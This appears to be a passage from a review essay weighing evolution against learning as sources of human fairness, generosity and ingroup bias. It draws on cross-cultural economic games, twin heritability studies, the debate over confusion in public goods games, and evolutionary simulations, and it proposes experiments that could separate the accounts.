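Henrich and colleagues ran ultimatum, dictator and public goods games in 15 small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers. They report in *Economic man in cross-cultural perspective* that people's behavior did not fit the assumption of pure self-interest in any of the societies. The societies also differed from one another more than earlier research had suggested. Average ultimatum offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to nearly 60% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

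People gave more in societies where they traded more in markets and where cooperation brought greater benefits in everyday life, as one would expect if people learn from the rewards of daily life and bring their habits into the games. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders refused offers of more than half. Henrich and colleagues connect this with local customs in which accepting a large gift creates an obligation. A universal preference for equal shares wouldn't be enough to explain refusals made for this reason.

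However, people in these societies could have an evolved ability to pick up local norms, which would produce the same variation. The comparison is strong evidence that experience shapes fairness, but it doesn't show that learning from reward is enough to produce it.

Similarity between societies is just as ambiguous. The 2025 experiment *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* found favouritism in every country it studied. The odds of a prosocial choice were 4.57 times higher when the other person was in the participant's own group, so someone who chose generously towards outsiders half the time would do so about 82% of the time towards insiders. Such a widespread bias might be inherited, but children could also learn it in the families and other groups that every society has.

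The gap between insiders and outsiders was larger among people with a stronger concern for others. Concern for others therefore doesn't simply cancel group bias, and researchers who test agents for only one of the two could miss a connection between them.

### Twin studies

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins behave more alike, and both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, genes probably explain the difference. A rough formula, with r for the correlation between twins, is:

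heritability ≈ 2 × (r identical − r fraternal)

Heritability is the share of variation between people that genetic differences account for. Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues (2007), in *Heritability of ultimatum game responder behavior*, asked Swedish twins for the lowest offer they would accept. Identical twins gave similar answers, but fraternal twins did not. According to *Genetics and Ultimatum Game* (2007), genes accounted for at least 40% of the variation. But Reuter, Felten and colleagues (2013), in *The influence of dopaminergic gene variants on decision making*, note that the twin study found no genetic influence on the behavior of proposers, the players who make the offers.

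The results for trust vary even more. According to *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms*, Cesarini and colleagues found correlations of 0.13 for identical and 0.07 for fraternal twins in American trust games, so the rough formula gives a heritability of 12%. The Swedish correlations were 0.25 and 0.01, which give 48%. That last figure can't be right, because identical twins share all their genes, so heritability can't exceed their correlation of 0.25. More careful modelling gave 10% for the Americans and 20% for the Swedes, with an interval from 3% to 38% for the Swedish estimate.

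Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014), in *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust*, found almost no genetic influence on trust in a sample of about a thousand people, but *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents* reports heritability of 57% for trust in people generally and 51% for trust in friends. Most of these studies used questionnaires, and no two used the same one. Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, found relatively small genetic effects on contributions to a shared fund. These effects were greater when participants knew that others had contributed more.

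Better estimates of heritability wouldn't settle where the behaviour came from, because heritability measures how much genes explain differences between people, not why people show the behaviour at all. Genes give nearly everyone ten fingers, but most differences in the number come from accidents, so its heritability is low. If evolution had given everybody the same taste for fairness, its heritability would be zero. Wallace and colleagues themselves say, in a passage quoted in *The Ultimatum Game* (2007), that heritability provides no direct evidence about the evolutionary process behind an average behaviour.

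A learned behaviour can also be highly heritable if genes affect how people learn. Jin, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested this with 93 pairs of twins (*Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis*). Each twin received 48 offers in an ultimatum game, ranging from 4% to 50% of the money. Half the offers supposedly came from people and half from a computer.

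Jin and colleagues assumed that each responder compares an offer with the share she has come to expect, and updates that expectation:

new norm = old norm + α × (share offered − old norm)

If she expects 40%, is offered 20% and has a learning rate α of 0.1, she will expect 38% next time. The best-fitting model assumed that people learned this way only from human proposers. People's starting norm and learning rate were both moderately heritable. The sample had only 48 identical and 45 fraternal twin pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the study illustrates how an inherited difference can affect fairness through learning.

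### Do people simply learn to keep their money?

The dispute over learning is most developed in research on the public goods game. Each member of a group gets some money and can put any amount of it into a shared fund, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the members. Typically, four players have 20 units each and the experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6. Each unit a player contributes then returns 0.4 to every member, so the group as a whole gains 0.6 but the contributor loses 0.6.

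In public goods games, people usually start by contributing about half of their money and contribute less as the game continues. One explanation is that they are willing to contribute if others do, and stop when others contribute too little. Burton-Chellew and West (2021) argue in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* that many players don't understand the game at first and gradually learn that contributing loses them money.

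The second explanation predicts a faster decline when players can see the effect of their own choices more clearly. Burton-Chellew and West measure this as the share of a player's possible range of payoffs that depends on her own contribution. If each unit returns R to its contributor in a group of N players, that share is:

influence = (1 − R) / [ (1 − R) + R × (N − 1) ]

With an R of 0.4, a player's influence falls from 43% with three players to 12% with twelve, because the others' contributions make the loss from her own harder to detect.

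Burton-Chellew and West tested this with people who put money into a "black box" and saw what came back, without knowing they were in a game with others. Contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds when players' influence was 43%, but ended just above 50% when it was 11% or 12%. In data from 237 published games with 17,940 players, contributions also fell faster where players had more influence.

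In other games, every unit a player contributed returned more to that player than it cost, so both selfish and generous players should have contributed everything. People at first contributed only about 66% of what they could, which confusion can explain but altruism can't.

In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) varied the information that 616 players received after each round. When players saw only their own earnings, contributions fell from 49% to 18% over nine rounds. When they saw only what others had contributed, contributions fell from 47% to 29%, which was not significantly faster than when they saw nothing.

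Before the main game, the same people played one round with computers, which can't benefit from a contribution, but 82% still contributed something, and the average contribution was 41%. Contributions in the game with people started at 47% to 49%, so concern for others might account for only six to eight percentage points of what they gave. When asked afterwards what had motivated them, 54% said they wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, 28% said they wanted equal outcomes, and 12% said they wanted to help the group.

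Critics doubt that confusion is so important. In *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality* (2013), Camerer replied to an earlier version of the argument and concluded that evidence from experiments, cultures and the brain shows that people are prosocial rather than mistaken. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues required participants to pass a quiz before playing and found that only 2.5% to 4% misunderstood the game.

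However, in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out that 74% of the participants in one of these experiments passed the quiz and still got Burton-Chellew's comprehension question wrong. It asks whether a player who wants to earn the most should base her contribution on what others contribute, and the correct answer is no. In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add that Wang and colleagues couldn't show that the quiz had reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with ordinary instructions.

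A more direct test is to tell people which choice earns them the most. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports that this made no statistically significant difference to contributions. But in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015) found that people stopped matching others' contributions when the consequences were clearer. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber raise another objection in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), reporting that simple learning can't reproduce the pattern that others attribute to conditional cooperation.

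There is strong evidence that people learn from their payoffs in these games, but much weaker evidence that they have little concern for others. People can be confused about a game and still care about the other players. Confusion is also a poor explanation for giving in the dictator game, where a gift obviously leaves the dictator with less.

Even if Burton-Chellew and West are right, they explain why contributions fall, not why people start by contributing about half. Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that people may mistake the game for a more familiar situation, such as a joint project that succeeds only if enough people help. In that case, people start with what they learned from earlier experience and slowly adjust during the experiment, much as a frozen agent's habit would fade if it began learning again.

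*Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, a study of more than 7,000 people in four countries, found that people who cooperated in one setting tended to do so in others and at later times. It notes that games can't show whether this stability comes from genes or surroundings.

### How selection could produce bias and generosity

Evolutionary models test whether the same behaviour could spread without learning. In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), Hammond and Axelrod simulated agents on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent inherited one of four colours, a rule for treating neighbours of its own colour and another for neighbours of other colours. Helping a neighbour lowered an agent's chance of reproducing by one percentage point and raised the neighbour's by three. Offspring appeared next to their parents, usually with the same traits.

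After 2,000 rounds, about three quarters of the agents helped only agents of their own colour, compared with the quarter expected if selection had favoured no particular rule. By Hamilton's rule, helping spreads here if relatedness is above one third. The agents couldn't recognise relatives or remember past behaviour, and no colour was better than another. But neighbours of the same colour were often relatives, so colour worked as a rough sign of kinship.

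In 2011, Delton, Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby studied people's generosity towards strangers they will never meet again. Their simulated agents received unreliable clues about whether they would meet a partner again, and inherited a tendency to cooperate with or defect against partners they thought they wouldn't. Over many generations, the agents became likely to cooperate even with such partners.

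A simplified calculation explains why. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 and gives her partner 3, and the partner cooperates until she defects. If they meet ten times, steady cooperation earns her 20 and defection earns 3. If they meet only once, cooperation earns 2 and defection 3. Let q be the probability that they will meet again. Cooperation earns more on average when:

17q > 1 − q, which means q > 1/18, or about 6%

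A player who is 90% sure she will never see her partner again should still cooperate, because missing out on a valuable relationship is a much bigger mistake than wasting a favour.

Economists and biologists call it weak reciprocity when individuals cooperate for long-term benefit, and strong reciprocity when they punish others at a loss to themselves and with no later gain. Guala reviews the evidence for both.

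Like the experiments with learning agents, these models don't show that selection produced the behaviour in people. The calculation for uncertain encounters would also work for an individual learner, because an agent that often met partners again, and couldn't reliably tell when it wouldn't, could learn from reward to cooperate with strangers. Delton and colleagues therefore identify a good reason to be generous, but either evolution or experience could have made people generous for that reason.

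### Evolution sets the rewards and learning sets the conduct

Evolution and learning can work together. Evolution may determine what people find rewarding and how quickly they learn, while experience determines how they pursue those rewards. Sugar tastes sweet to a newborn, for example, but a child has to learn where the biscuits are kept. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, a 2024 paper, argues that humans evolved to be flexible enough to learn which forms of cooperation pay. The agents with evolved reward networks in Cleanup and Harvest similarly combined evolved rewards with learned behaviour.

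To see how this differs from learning alone, suppose the agent at the 6:2 ratio in the two-colour example also has an inherited taste for its own colour, which raises the value of each meeting with that colour from 1 to 1.1. The table shows how much more the agent values its own colour than the other.

| Meetings so far | Learning alone | Learning with an inherited taste |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
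| 28 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 140 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 280 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At first, the two agents are almost impossible to tell apart, and most of the bias in both comes from unequal experience. The difference becomes clear only after long contact. A short experiment could therefore lead researchers to attribute all the bias to learning, or to miss how much learning adds to a small inherited preference.

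Both agents also learn to value the other colour, but more slowly. This fits evidence cited by Köster and colleagues that bias in minimal groups comes mainly from positive feelings about one's own group rather than negative feelings about others. But Tajfel and Turner's theory of self-esteem can also explain these feelings.

### Predictions that would separate the accounts

Contact between groups offers the clearest tests of where group bias comes from. The table compares three explanations: learning alone, the evolved alliance detector that Tooby and Cosmides proposed, and an evolved preference for people like oneself.

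| Situation | Learning alone | Alliance detector | Inherited taste plus learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier experience of groups | No bias | Bias if there are signs of an alliance | Small bias if the child can tell who is like her |
| More contact with the other group than one's own | Bias towards the other group for a time | Bias towards one's allies | Depends on the strength of the taste |
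| Long and equally rewarding contact | Bias disappears | Bias lasts while the alliance does | Bias shrinks but doesn't disappear |
| Alliances change but contact stays the same | Little change at first | Rapid change | Little change at first |

In 2001, Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides had people watch an argument between two teams, each with black and white members, and then asked who had said what. When shirt colours made the teams obvious, people confused teammates with each other more often and speakers of the same race less often. A few minutes were enough to weaken a habit of sorting people by race that years of experience could have formed. This supports the idea that humans evolved to detect alliances, although people may also have learned over the years that teams matter more than appearance in an argument. The experiment measured how people categorise others. To test group bias, it would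 need a choice in which favouring a group means giving something up.

The timing of contact is another useful test. In the two-colour example, six meetings with the other colour leave its estimated value at 0.47 whether they happen first or last. But early meetings should have more effect if people have a sensitive period, and late meetings should have more effect if new learning overwrites old, as it can in a neural network.

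In 2005, Sangrigoli and colleagues tested adults born in Korea whom French families had adopted between the ages of three and nine. Like other French people, the adoptees recognised white faces better than Asian ones. This suggests that any sensitive period for recognising faces lasts well beyond infancy, but the study didn't measure which group the adoptees favoured.

Researchers could control contact more exactly by assigning volunteers to two invented groups and giving everyone the same number of equally rewarding meetings with the other group, either early or late. The researchers would have to choose the partners, because volunteers with little early contact might otherwise avoid the other group later. Timing would then seem to matter even for learners with no sensitive period.

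The best test for fairness and altruism is to change what people are used to. People seem to cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma after playing games that reward coordination. The neural networks that Spiliopoulos trained predict that people will cooperate less after games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. To find out how long such a habit lasts, researchers could have volunteers play an anonymous dictator game every week for several months, always with a new recipient.

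If giving is only a habit from everyday life, it should decline as people learn that these gifts bring nothing back, although everyday life would keep reinforcing the habit between games. If people find giving rewarding in itself, giving should level off above zero. A further comparison, based on Delton and colleagues' model, would give some volunteers much stronger proof that nobody can identify them. If people give because they can't rule out a future meeting, those volunteers should give less. If giving stayed the same however strong the proof, researchers would have to consider whether people care directly about the recipient or follow a norm even when nobody can check.
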